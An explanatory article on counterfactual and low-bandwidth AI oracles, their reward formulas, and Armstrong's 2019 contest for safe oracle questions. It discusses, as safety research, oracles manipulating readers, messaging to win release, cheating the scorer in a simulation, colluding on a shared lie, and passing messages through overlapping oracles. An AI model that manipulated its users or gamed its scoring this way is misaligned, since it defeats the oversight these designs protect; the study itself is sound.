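# Choosing questions for a counterfactual oracle, and the 2019 contest to find them

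## How a counterfactual oracle is asked and scored

A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering AI system that earns reward only on the rare occasions when a random draw hides its answer from people and an automatic system scores the answer instead. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the design in 2017. The term *oracle* is older and refers to any AI system that only answers questions. Oracles are appealing because people might still be able to consult a very capable AI that they would not trust to act on its own. The protection that Armstrong and O'Rorke added rules out many of the questions people would most like to ask, and in 2019 Armstrong ran a public contest to find good ones that remain.

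### How answers influence people

An oracle cannot act in the world itself, but people act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI systems without goals, notes that this would give any oracle with goals of its own an indirect way to pursue them.

Text alone can change people's views a good deal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 typed conversations. On British policy questions, the AI systems shifted people's agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had picked the topics and researched them for about eight paid hours. These systems had instructions to persuade, which an oracle would not have. The experiments do not show whether an oracle would have any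 reason to influence its readers, which depends on how it earns its reward.

Rewarding accuracy is harmless for most forecasts. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a reward formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting what it expects. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition. Let q be the forecaster's true probabilities and S(p, q) the score it expects from reporting p. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if any report other than q does worse. This definition assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster chooses p. Once people read the forecast and react to it, q changes with p, and the rule no longer guarantees that the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

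Their example is a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the strength of that number, so that the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run makes that the true probability. Each is a self-confirming prediction, one that helps bring about what it predicts. Suppose the newspaper scores its AI by the quadratic scoring rule, under which the score is twice the probability the AI gave to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities it announced. Announcing 10% scores 0.82 on average, and so does announcing 90%. But announcing that a run is certain raises the real probability to 94.6% and scores 0.892 on average, more than any other announcement. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore slightly inaccurate,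 and it will very likely ruin the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are situations in which an accurate forecast exists but a different one scores higher.

### One episode, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is to reward the oracle for accuracy only when nobody has read its answer. An episode, the period from asking a question to scoring the answer, runs as follows.

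1. People put a question to the oracle. The question fixes a target, F, which is the quantity, text or event to predict: for example, the price of a company's shares a week from now.
2. The oracle produces its answer, o, and the answer goes into a sealed store.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability ε, the erasure probability, which might be 1 in 100.
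4. If there is no erasure (the read case), the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they open the answer and use it.
5. If there is an erasure (the erased case), no person ever reads the answer. The episode stays open until the true value of F is available, and an automatic scorer then compares o with F and pays the reward.

The draw comes after the answer for a reason Paul Christiano explained in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which describes nearly the same scheme for overseeing AI systems. If any case may be scored and the learner cannot predict which, it cannot tell the cases that train it from the cases in which people rely on it, so a learner that behaves well in training must also behave well when people rely on it.

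The oracle is shut down before anyone reads its answer, so that nothing readers do can add to its reward. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested that an oracle could answer every question with a message designed to win its release, and collect its reward once somebody read it. Armstrong replied that the episode would already be over by then.

After an erasure, people also have to resist asking again. If they request another answer, they end up reading an oracle's forecast, which can again influence the target. The same commenters raised the idea of an oracle that assumes all its future answers will be erased too, but Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller. An oracle that expects n erasures in a row is predicting a world with probability εⁿ (one in a million for three questions at ε = 1/100), in which its users have probably grown frustrated and begun to behave oddly.

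Wei Dai's 2019 *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme in a form that may be more familiar to readers who know machine learning. In this version, erasure means that the current episode has been randomly selected as a training example. The scorer can simply measure the distance between the answer and the true value, and the answer stays isolated until it is scored. Meanwhile, people may look at the question and even do the work that produces the true value.

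### The reward formula and the best answer

The whole arrangement fits in one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o).

R is the oracle's reward for the episode. The indicator I_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it does not. S is the rule for scoring the answer o against the target F. Multiplying by I_E makes the reward zero whenever the answer is read.

For a numerical target the simplest choice is squared error, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², which is zero for a perfect answer and negative for any other. The read case contributes nothing to the expected reward, which leaves

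E(R) = −ε · E[(F − o)² | E].

(The E in front of a bracket means "expected value"; the E after the bar is the erasure event.) Write μ for E(F | E), the expected value of the target given erasure. Since nobody reads an erased answer, o has no effect on F in that case, and μ is a fixed number. The expected squared error then splits in two:

E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (o − μ)².

The oracle can't control the variance of F. The other term reaches its minimum, zero, when o = μ, so the best answer is E(F | E). The value of ε doesn't affect which answer is best, because it shrinks the rewards of all answers by the same factor.

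Suppose that, if the oracle's answer is erased, the share price will be 40 or 60 with equal probability. Answering 50 gives an expected squared error of 100, while answering 40 or 60 gives 200. The oracle gains nothing from an answer that would frighten investors and drive the price to zero, because it is scored only when the answer is erased and no investor sees it.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the effect in the same way. It draws the design as two linked copies of the world, the actual one and one in which no one reads the answer. Reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim by a different method, proposing a predictor whose training never draws on the consequences of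 releasing its answers.

The derivation assumes that the oracle maximises only the reward of its current episode, and that nobody, including the oracle, can influence or foresee the erasure draw. The work on choosing questions takes both assumptions as given. If the oracle could influence the draw, it would do well to prevent erasure, because the formula with squared error gives an erased answer at most zero and a read answer always exactly zero.

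### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke offered a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which must pick its answer from a short list that people draw up in advance. People read the answer and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next, so its predictions can still be self-confirming. The short list is the protection, because a choice among ten harmless options leaves no room for an argument, a threat or computer code. There is some evidence that limiting what an AI can write makes a difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI systems to the message length and typing speed of human debaters, the systems lost their whole advantage over debaters who had trained against them. The systems were still influential, since those debaters were themselves moving opinion by nearly 10 percentage points, but they were allowed fifty words a message, which is far more than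 one item from a list.

### Armstrong's simulation

In 2019 Armstrong wrote a small program to compare the designs. On each turn an oracle outputs a number x between −5 and 5, the simulated world returns a number y, and the oracle's loss is (x − y)². The average of y depends on the x that was released. Armstrong also set the loss to zero at x = 2.5, to represent a cheating output that tricks the users or hacks the scoring. The smallest loss without cheating is 0.25, at x = −2.5.

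An oracle that could choose any of 101 values, from −5.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, tried them out, found the cheat and from then on output only 2.5. A low-bandwidth oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers in that range could not output 2.5. Over 1,000 runs, it settled on −2 about half the time and on −3 the other half, with an average loss of 1 either way. Ignoring its own influence did not protect a third oracle, which just averaged the values of y so far. It drifted to 4 in 69.3% of runs, where its loss was 16, and got stuck at the lower limit of −5 in the rest.

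For the counterfactual oracle, the program erased 1 turn in 10, sending out 0 instead of the number the oracle had chosen. On those turns, y averaged 1. The oracle learned only from the erased turns, and its output soon converged on 1, the correct value.

The program illustrates the incentives but is a weak test of them, because Armstrong put the cheat there by hand. The comparison is also not quite even, because the counterfactual oracle learned by averaging while the one that cheated learned by searching. But a searching oracle with the counterfactual oracle's reward would not have gained from the cheat either, since on an erased turn an output of 2.5 has an expected loss of 3.25, against 1 for an output of 1.

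### Three tests for a question

A question for a counterfactual oracle has to pass three tests. The first is that a program must be able to score the answer without a person reading it. A question about a share price passes, but "Is this policy wise?" fails as worded, because no program can look up the true answer and measure how far the oracle's answer is from it.

The true answer must also become available in time to score the oracle. The horizon, T, is the time from the question to its target, and in the erased case the episode has to stay open that long. If the question concerns the climate in 2100, the scorer can't score the answer for decades, and the oracle learns nothing from it until then.

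Last, the answer must help the people who read it, which is difficult because it forecasts a world in which they never received it. In Armstrong's program the oracle's answer is 1, but when people do read a 1, the average of y rises to 2. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, treats this as a reason to give up such questions altogether, because anyone who has read the answer knows that its premise is false, and where the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is strong for share prices and bank runs, but weak where readers cannot affect the target, as with next week's rainfall. For warnings, the difference between the two worlds is what makes the answer useful. A safety engineer would like to read a forecast of the accident that will happen if nobody hears the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning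 in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves.

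## The 2019 contest: rules, entries and prizes

In the summer of 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that pass these tests (Armstrong 2019, *Contest*). Entrants could write questions for either of his two designs, the counterfactual oracle or the low-bandwidth oracle, and a question should get useful information out of the oracle without adding to the risk. He posted the offer on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and people entered by commenting under the post.

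The exact opening date is uncertain. *Bounties (closed)*, LessWrong's index of past prize offers, dates the post to 31 July 2019. But *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time*, the 8 July issue of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest, already listed the contest in its news. Entrants therefore had at least seven weeks before the deadline at the end of 31 August in any time zone. The *August 2019 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also announced the prize. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Armstrong was a research associate there.

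The *Contest* thread grew to 154 comments, which contain 25 entries for the counterfactual oracle, 41 for the low-bandwidth oracle, and about seven that name both designs or neither. The 41 entries exaggerate the interest in low-bandwidth oracles, because one person wrote 12 of them as one-line questions in a single comment. Wei Dai submitted about ten entries across both designs.

### The rules

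Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question for each design. He kept the other $300 to share among entries that did not win, mainly for interesting ideas "that don't quite work". Each entry had to start with "Submission", name its design and be in its own comment thread. People could enter as often as they liked and comment on anyone's entry. Armstrong also suggested that entrants describe the physical setup, what the oracle would be trying to maximise or predict, and what its users would do after an erasure.

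In his one worked example, a funder has a million AI safety projects to choose from and wants to know which would perform best. With a low-bandwidth oracle, the funder asks for the name of a team, A, and then draws another team, B, at random. After a year, people judge which team did better, and the oracle earns its reward if they choose A. With a counterfactual oracle, the funder commits to the following procedure if the answer is erased: it will draw two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle names the team it expects to beat others most consistently.

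In the counterfactual version, any given team has a two-in-a-million chance of being one of the pair, so with ε at 1/100 the funder would test the oracle's choice only about once in 50 million episodes. The low-bandwidth version tests the choice every time, but the funder and the judges know which team the oracle recommended.

### The edit after the first entries

Several early entries did not explain how to score the answer, and Armstrong then updated the post to require entrants to decide how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle runs once per episode and must receive its reward by the end, so people have to measure or estimate the outcome by then.

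One of Armstrong's sample entries is simple. He would give a low-bandwidth oracle a list of his friends and ask which of them would surprise him most over the next two weeks. He would then decide which friend had surprised him most, and the oracle's loss would be 0 if it had picked that friend and 1 otherwise. He offered this as an example of good format, not of a good question.

Many entries lacked a way to score the answer or a list of possible answers. One person proposed asking "What is good?", hoping that the search for an answer would keep a self-improving AI on course. Another commenter pointed out that the AI needs some way to find out how well it has done, and that nobody can score a definition of "good" without already having one. The 12 one-line questions included "Which global risk is neglected?" and a question about how to win the contest. Armstrong replied that none could go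 to a low-bandwidth oracle, because they came without a list of possible answers. They might work for a counterfactual oracle after some changes, but he thought that letting it write unrestricted replies would be highly dangerous.

Even when an entry limited the oracle to a short list of answers, it still needed a way to score them. One entry asked for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations, and offered a handful of standard explanations to choose from. The entrant expected a false answer to fit the evidence less and less well over time, but an episode has to end, and nobody would know the right answer by then. Another entry asked whether to release an AI that its makers believed to be aligned, meaning that its goals matched theirs. That question has only two possible answers, but a commenter saw no obvious way to reward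 the correct one.

Promises of later rewards conflicted with the same rule. One entrant proposed asking a counterfactual oracle for useful advice and promising to reward it once people had become too powerful for it to harm them. That could take decades, and someone would also have to read the erased advice to judge whether it was useful.

The edit also told entrants that they generally could not use other oracles on the same problem unless they explained why this would work. One low-bandwidth entry relied on several oracles. A program would compare their mathematical proofs and show people a result only if all the oracles agreed. The entry assumed that honest oracles would give the same answer, while dishonest ones would lie in different ways. A commenter doubted this because one lie might be the most profitable, and dishonest oracles would then agree on it.

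On 25 August, in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Armstrong (2019) complained that some entrants had not understood the designs. He reminded them that every question needed an automated way to check the answer. In practice he was less strict about low-bandwidth oracles, whose answers people read anyway. Both entries he later chose for that design rely on human judgement.

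### The prizes

Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* on 17 June 2020, nine and a half months after the deadline, and apologised for the delay. He divided the money as follows.

| Prize | Winner | Armstrong's reason |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai | The most useful of the entries that ask what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves |
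| $350, low-bandwidth oracle (shared) | Wei Dai and William_S | Wei Dai's idea for predicting crime, and William_S's for criticising plans |
| $150 | cousin_it | Finding the "bucket chain" flaw, in which a message passes back in time through oracles with overlapping horizons |
| $50 | evhub (the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger) | Using oracles for iterated amplification, which trains a model to match a person who can put subquestions to it |
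| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of evhub's idea that improved Armstrong's understanding of Christiano's approach and of his own |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using oracles to see how predictable history was |
| $25 | romeostevensit | A very thorough outline of the issues around oracles |

Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize for a group of entries, and Armstrong thought any one of them deserved it. One was to ask an oracle to predict the best future posts on a research forum.

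Gurkenglas proposed having the oracle draw a graph of how well an idealised predictor does as it works through the records of human history. This predictor, the Solomonoff prior, treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. The curve should flatten as the predictor discards bad explanations. If it became a straight line very early, that would suggest the predictor had found the laws of the universe and was simulating them. An unusually flat stretch during the Cold War would mean the predictor had learned to expect no nuclear war, because only histories without one leave people to keep the records. Armstrong found the idea fascinating but had "no idea how to make this work precisely". The entry gives no list of possible graphs and no way to score one.

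The outline by romeostevensit is a set of notes and does not propose a question. It treats a question as a form with a blank to fill in, and sorts questions by how they narrow a search. It also separates predictions, which give the future state of a system, from explanations, which give a more compact account of its causes. It turns to security near the end, with the question of how hackers manage to widen a channel meant to carry only a few bits.

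### Locating evidence of serious crime

Wei Dai called the first low-bandwidth winner "Pre-Crime 2". People ask the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime anyone is committing or planning. Each possible answer is a pair of coordinates on Earth and an entry from a list of places to look, such as "basement" or "browser history". If investigators find enough evidence there, they search the people it implicates more intrusively, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime this second search uncovers. Wei Dai suggested that the system could support a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to reduce the risk of human extinction.

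Reading a forecast can make it false. This question avoids that problem because the evidence already exists when the oracle answers, which also lets investigators check the answer quickly.

It is less clear that the oracle has low bandwidth. Dividing the Earth's surface into squares ten metres across, with ten places to look in each, gives about 50 trillion possible answers, compared with about eight in Armstrong's sample entry. Each answer is still only a place to search, but the oracle has far more freedom to choose whom the police will investigate.

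The reward could also lead to many fruitless searches. An oracle that maximises the expected seriousness of the crime may choose a search with a 1% chance of uncovering a planned massacre over one that is certain to uncover a burglary, and the entry includes no penalty for searching innocent people. The frequency of fruitless searches would depend on the scale for seriousness, which Wei Dai left open.

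### Picking the most useful criticism of a plan

The other low-bandwidth winner, William_S's "Plan Criticism", starts from a plan for building an aligned AI. People list lines of thought that might reveal problems with the plan, such as open questions, possible failures and objections. The oracle picks one line of thought, and people pick another at random. They think about both for a fixed period and judge which was more useful, giving great weight to any that exposes a fatal problem they had missed. The oracle is rewarded if they prefer its choice.

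The judges can compare the oracle's choice with the random alternative, as in Armstrong's funding example, so they don't have to measure usefulness on an absolute scale.

But rewarding the oracle only for winning the comparison ignores how much better the winner is. Suppose one line of thought reliably yields a modest insight and would beat a random alternative 90% of the time, while another has a 30% chance of exposing a fatal flaw and is otherwise worthless. The oracle does best by choosing the first, even though the people who wrote the plan would probably much prefer the second. A reward proportional to judged usefulness would remove this bias, but people would then need a scale after all.

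People may also work harder on a line of thought because they know the oracle chose it. Another low-bandwidth entry, about choosing among a million experiments, avoids this problem. The oracle ranks all the experiments, and a program stores the ranking and draws three at random. People carry out those three without knowing the oracle's ranking, and independent experts then rank the results by how much practical knowledge they produced. The oracle gets a positive score only if its order for the three matches the experts'. People could even do the experiments before switching the oracle on, as long as they kept the results from it.

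Neither method ensures that the judges recognise real progress. In a similar entry, an oracle picks the passage of a research text that most deserves further study. Its author admitted that this method would reward apparent rather than actual insight.

### Complaints about the format

Some entrants asked what kind of oracle they should write for. One asked whether to assume that researchers had solved two known problems with training: models that end up pursuing goals of their own, and models that behave differently in situations unlike those they were trained on. Armstrong answered that people could assume either, depending on their suggestion. Wei Dai then asked how capable the oracle was, since Armstrong's examples seemed to need superhuman intelligence and a world with such an oracle might also contain many AI systems almost as capable. Partly for fairness, Wei Dai wanted Armstrong to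 state his own views in advance, because there was one main prize for each design and Armstrong was unlikely to choose an entry whose assumptions he found implausible.

Armstrong declined to recommend any assumptions. He replied that the ideal entry would have huge benefits and complete safety while assuming very little, but he expected a trade-off. The winner might be a very effective idea with minimal assumptions or an even more effective one with stronger assumptions. His answer left room for unusual ideas, but it also made the entries hard to compare, because a question that is safe for a forecaster slightly better than today's experts may not be safe for one that is vastly more intelligent.

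Christiano raised a more basic objection while discussing evhub's entry. A typical argument in the thread was that the oracle would not manipulate people because doing so would not increase its reward. Christiano instead wanted arguments that a model with the desired property exists and that training would find it. Wei Dai took this as a criticism of the contest itself, since Armstrong seemed to be asking for arguments from incentives and would presumably reward the entries that did well by that standard. Christiano replied that he was objecting to reasoning from incentives, and that the objection was stronger against some forms of it than others. The objection is little help in choosing between the entries, because nearly all of them take the oracle's motives as given.

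In a comment on Armstrong's August reminder, Wei Dai also suggested that future contests reserve some of the prize money for good comments. Entrants had a reason to find fault with rival entries, but anyone else who noticed a flaw would earn nothing for explaining it. Armstrong called this a good idea. Of the $300 he could distribute as he wished, he gave $200 to cousin_it and Christiano for finding problems with proposals.

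### Later references to the contest

Most of the later references come from the same forum. They include a link to the contest in a July 2020 question about the dangers of asking a future language model to write an Alignment Forum post, and links to the results in three 2022 comments on a post about getting from an unaligned AI to an aligned one.

The most recent is a comment of 5 March 2026 on a post about making AI systems harder to steal. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a small model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its draft. The stronger model contributes only ten bits, so its owners can set a much lower limit on how much data may leave their computers. On harder sets of test problems, the small model corrected between 7% and 38% of the answers it had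 got wrong by itself.

One reader proposed using the same arrangement to get help from a powerful, untrusted model. A weaker, trusted model would take all the actions, and the powerful one would only answer its yes-or-no questions. This is close to a low-bandwidth oracle. The comment of 5 March recommended Armstrong's contest "for inspiration" but did not single out any entries.

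## Writing a question that can be scored

Many entries in the *Contest* thread were little more than a question in plain English. An oracle that maximises its reward gives whatever answer scores best, however people worded the question, so they have to fix five things before they ask:

1. The target, F, which they must define closely enough that any two people who looked it up would write down the same value.
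2. The record from which the scorer will read F. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a "pre-defined source".
3. The scoring formula, S(F, o), including what it pays if the record turns out to be missing.
4. The commitment, which covers what people will do after an erasure and what they will refrain from doing.
5. The date of scoring, which must come after the true value is known.

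One entrant, who had been a forecaster in a tournament called the Good Judgment Project, described a question there that asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters thought lasting peace unlikely and gave a low probability, but the countries did sign, and the treaty broke down two days later. Forecasters would have scored best by predicting a very temporary treaty, which was not what the people asking wanted to know about. Vaguer wording does not help, because if someone asks whether a country will be "safe" in their own sense of the word, the oracle has to predict that person's future opinion.

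Another entrant got the reward formula wrong. The plan was to commission a book or screenplay that would raise public support for life extension research, ask the oracle to predict the finished text, and reward the oracle based on sales or opinion polls. But after an erasure the public reads the commissioned author's text, and the oracle's hidden answer can't affect sales or polls, so every answer would earn the same reward.

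Armstrong was careless about the date in one of his own sample questions. He asked a low-bandwidth oracle which of a thousand companies would gain the most value over the week, but had them ranked at the end of the month. If the program measured the whole month's gain, the oracle would name the company that gained the most over the month, even if another gained more over the week.

The easiest way to settle these details may be to use questions that already have them. One entrant proposed giving the oracle questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site where each question has a date and rules for deciding the outcome. The oracle's score would be the points its forecasts would have earned there.

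### A share price one month ahead

In Armstrong's sample entry, the counterfactual oracle predicts Google's share price next month. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted price and the actual price after an erasure. If nobody sees the answer, the programmers will not ask this or any other oracle the question again for a month. Armstrong thought the answers would show the company's true value and could eventually remove noise from the stock market.

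Suppose the programmers ask on 1 September, with ε at 1/100, and the oracle answers $1,200. In 99 cases out of 100, they shut it down, give it no reward and read the number. In the remaining case, the number stays hidden until 1 October, when a program looks up the price. If the price is $1,260, the loss is 60², or 3,600. With an answer of $1,250, the loss would have been 100.

The entry does not specify which price the program looks up, and this can make the oracle's answer misleading. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company will split each share into 20 during the month, which would cut a price of $1,200 to $60. If the recorded prices are not adjusted for splits, the oracle's best answer is 0.9 × 1,200 + 0.1 × 60 = $1,086. Readers would think it was forecasting a fall of almost 10%, even though the oracle predicted no change in the company's value. The programmers can avoid this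 by naming a split-adjusted price series.

Armstrong and O'Rorke use symbols to explain the reason for promising not to ask again. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events of two oracles. The programmers want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F given both erasures. But if the first oracle expects them to consult a second, it will answer E(F | E₁), which is conditioned only on its own erasure.

Their promise does not bind anyone else. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagined several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market, with separate random draws. When one group's answer is erased, investors still read the other groups' answers, so each oracle learns from prices that other oracles have influenced. The groups could prevent this by sharing a single draw.

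Readers also can't tell from a single expected price how uncertain the oracle is. Armstrong and O'Rorke allow several questions in one episode, with the scores added together. The programmers could ask for the expected price and the expected square of the price. Subtracting the square of the first number from the second gives the variance.

They could also ask which range the price is most likely to fall in, and with what probability. Let the oracle name a range x and a probability o, and let I be 1 if the price falls in x and 0 otherwise. Squared error, which gives the score −(I − o)², fails here because the oracle can get the maximum score of 0 by naming a range that the price cannot reach and giving it a probability of 0. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a family of formulas that avoid this problem, the simplest of which is 2oI − o². If the range has a true probability of p, the expected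 score is 2op − o². This is highest at o = p, where it equals p², so the oracle does best by naming the most likely range and reporting its true probability.

### Asking what would happen if people did X

Many useful questions are conditional. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example "will this medical treatment work". The answer yields useful information only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure and the scorer receives the result, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the answer with. The commitment for a question about X must therefore include doing X after an erasure.

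A commitment to run a trial after an erasure also has to include finishing it. Suppose a treatment has a 40% chance of working. After an erasure, the doctors will complete the trial if the treatment works, but abandon it half the time if the treatment fails. If the scorer ignores abandoned trials, the treatment works in 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%, of the scored trials, so the oracle's best answer is 57%. Counting an abandoned trial as a failure brings the best answer back to 40%.

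Wei Dai's entry "Superintelligent Agents" builds a decision procedure from conditional questions. A committee asks "What would happen if the next action is X?" for a series of candidate actions, then asks what the committee would recommend if it knew all the predicted consequences. If an erasure occurs, the committee takes action X and writes a description of what followed. Wei Dai later thought it might be better for the committee to give the consequences a numerical score.

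Keeping this promise can be harmful. With ε at 1/100, a committee that asks about 20 actions has an 18% chance of an erasure (1 − 0.99²⁰). If one happens, the committee must take the action it was asking about, however bad. It could lower ε for the riskier actions without changing the best answer, but the oracle would then have fewer scored cases to learn from. And if the committee would refuse to take an action, the oracle isn't rewarded for predicting that action's consequences well.

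### Choosing among a million teams

Sometimes people can try only a few of the options they ask about. In Armstrong's funding example, after an erasure, the funder draws two teams at random from a million and compares them. A natural rule rewards the oracle if the team it named is one of the two and does better. With an erasure probability ε of 1/100, this rule tests the oracle's choice only about twice in 100 million episodes.

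For an oracle that can already reason well about the teams, this rarity does not matter. Its expected reward for naming team A is

ε × (2/1,000,000) × P(A beats a random rival).

The first two factors are the same for every team, so the best answer is the team most likely to win.

A system that has to learn from scored cases would almost never receive feedback. With a shortlist of ten teams, the chance of drawing the named one rises to 2 in 10, and the scorer tests the oracle's choice in 2 out of 1,000 episodes. This is 100,000 times as often, but a funder who asked once a year would still wait 500 years, on average, for one test.

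The funder could do much better by asking for a forecast for every team, such as the mark out of 100 that a panel would give it after a year's funding. After every erasure, the scorer could then check the forecasts for the two teams drawn, so the oracle would get feedback in 1 episode out of 100, even with all million teams on the list. Each forecast affects the reward only when the funder draws that team, so the oracle does best by giving an honest forecast for every team.

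When the oracle names a single team, the funder must also give every team the same chance of being drawn. Suppose the funder draws promising teams more often to avoid wasting money. Team A has a 60% chance of beating its rival and a 10% chance of being drawn, while team B has a 90% chance of winning but only a 1% chance of being drawn. The oracle's expected reward is then higher for naming A (0.06) than B (0.009). If the draw is uneven, dividing each reward by the chance of drawing that team corrects the bias.

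### Scoring an answer only when a random draw matches it

An entrant called sandfort turned the funding example into a general method for converting low-bandwidth questions into counterfactual ones. The oracle picks an answer, o, from a list of m answers. After an erasure, people randomly draw an answer, l, from the same list and act on it. They then work out R(l), the reward a low-bandwidth oracle would have earned for giving that answer. The counterfactual oracle receives R(l) if o = l, and minus infinity otherwise.

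The infinite penalty breaks the recipe. Whatever the oracle answers, the draw fails to match it with probability 1 − 1/m, so for any list of two or more answers the expected reward after an erasure is

(1/m) · E[R(o)] + (1 − 1/m) · (−∞) = −∞.

Every answer then has an expected reward of minus infinity, so the oracle has no reason to prefer a good one. Replacing minus infinity with any finite constant c, such as zero, fixes this. The expected reward becomes (1/m) · E[R(o)] + (1 − 1/m) · c. The second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by choosing the answer with the highest E[R(o)].

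People have to act on l after every erasure, without knowing whether it matched the oracle's answer. If a program told them to act only after a match, they would learn the answer from the instruction.

The entry's author did not think one such oracle would be safer than a low-bandwidth oracle. Its advantage is that people rarely have to evaluate the outcome, so they can run many oracles in sequence and stop at the first erasure. In sandfort's example, each oracle adds a piece of advice on making a more effective processor, and after an erasure people try to build the processor from the advice they have so far. If 20 oracles each chose among 32 pieces of advice and ε were 1/100, people would receive the full series 82% of the time. The series would contain 100 bits, but each time an oracle runs, the chance that the scorer judges its answer on its merits is only 1 in 3,200.

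Armstrong and O'Rorke warn that answers that are safe individually can be dangerous together. They accept a series of low-bandwidth oracles only if people can settle each oracle's reward before starting the next. sandfort's series meets this condition because an oracle whose answer is read immediately receives its reward of zero.

Another entrant applied the same idea to free text. People want an n-bit text that answers a question. They can recognise a correct answer, but they fear that certain texts would persuade them to release the oracle. After an erasure, they generate n random bits and check whether the resulting text is correct. The oracle earns a point if the text is correct and matches its prediction.

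The entrant counts being released as worth a full point to the oracle. Let p be the chance that the random text leads people to release it. Predicting a correct answer is then worth 1/2ⁿ + p, and any other prediction is worth p. The oracle gains nothing by predicting a text that would lead people to release it, because if that text came up, they would release it whatever it had predicted.

This is sandfort's recipe with c = 0 and a list of 2ⁿ answers. Even at 20 bits, which is less than three typed characters, the random text would match the prediction in only about one in a million erasures. At 100 bits the chance is below 1 in 10³⁰, so no feasible amount of training would teach a system to prefer the correct answer. The entrant also admitted that people might accept some wrong texts as correct. The oracle would predict one of those if it did not know the right answer, or if people accepted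 the wrong text more often than the right one. If a program can check answers, the random text is unnecessary, because the program can check the oracle's hidden answer directly.

### What research on decision markets adds

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same difficulty in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each action a decision maker could take, and the decision maker then picks one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that A would finish the project on time and an 80% chance that B would. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. Reporting those figures earns the expert nothing, because the manager hires B and the market pays only for improving the forecast about the person hired. The expert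 can profit by pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

Chen and colleagues proved that a market can make honesty the uniquely best policy only if the decision maker might take any of the available actions. If the probability of taking action a is d_a, the market can divide an ordinary proper score by d_a. Writing s_a for the score of the forecast about action a, the expected total is

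Σ d_a · (1/d_a) · E[s_a] = Σ E[s_a].

The probabilities cancel, so experts gain nothing by influencing the choice. But payments for unlikely actions become very large, and the market's possible loss grows without limit as any probability approaches zero.

A random draw after an erasure protects a counterfactual oracle's forecasts in the same way. The oracle gets no reward when people read its forecasts, so those people can take the best action every time.

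Social scientists have tried randomised choice. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 researchers trade on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up. The team promised to repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. Payoffs were scaled in inverse proportion to the chance of selection, so those for the random pair were multiplied by 8.5. Ten of the top 12 experiments replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The forecasts were informative, but the study had no market without a random draw for comparison, so it does not show that the draw made traders more honest. Random choice was also low-risk here, because repeating an uninteresting online experiment does little harm.

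When a bad choice could do a lot of harm, people may want to avoid the random draw. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes using other forecasters' reports in place of outcomes that nobody observes. This would be risky with oracles, because they might all give the same false report.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) instead makes two or more predictors compete. Hudson starts from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The decision maker takes whichever action the forecaster rates higher, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Honest forecasts lead to the better action and an expected score of −0.69. If the forecaster rates the better action at only 20% and the worse one at its true 25%, the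 decision maker takes the worse one. The expected score then rises to −0.56, because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict.

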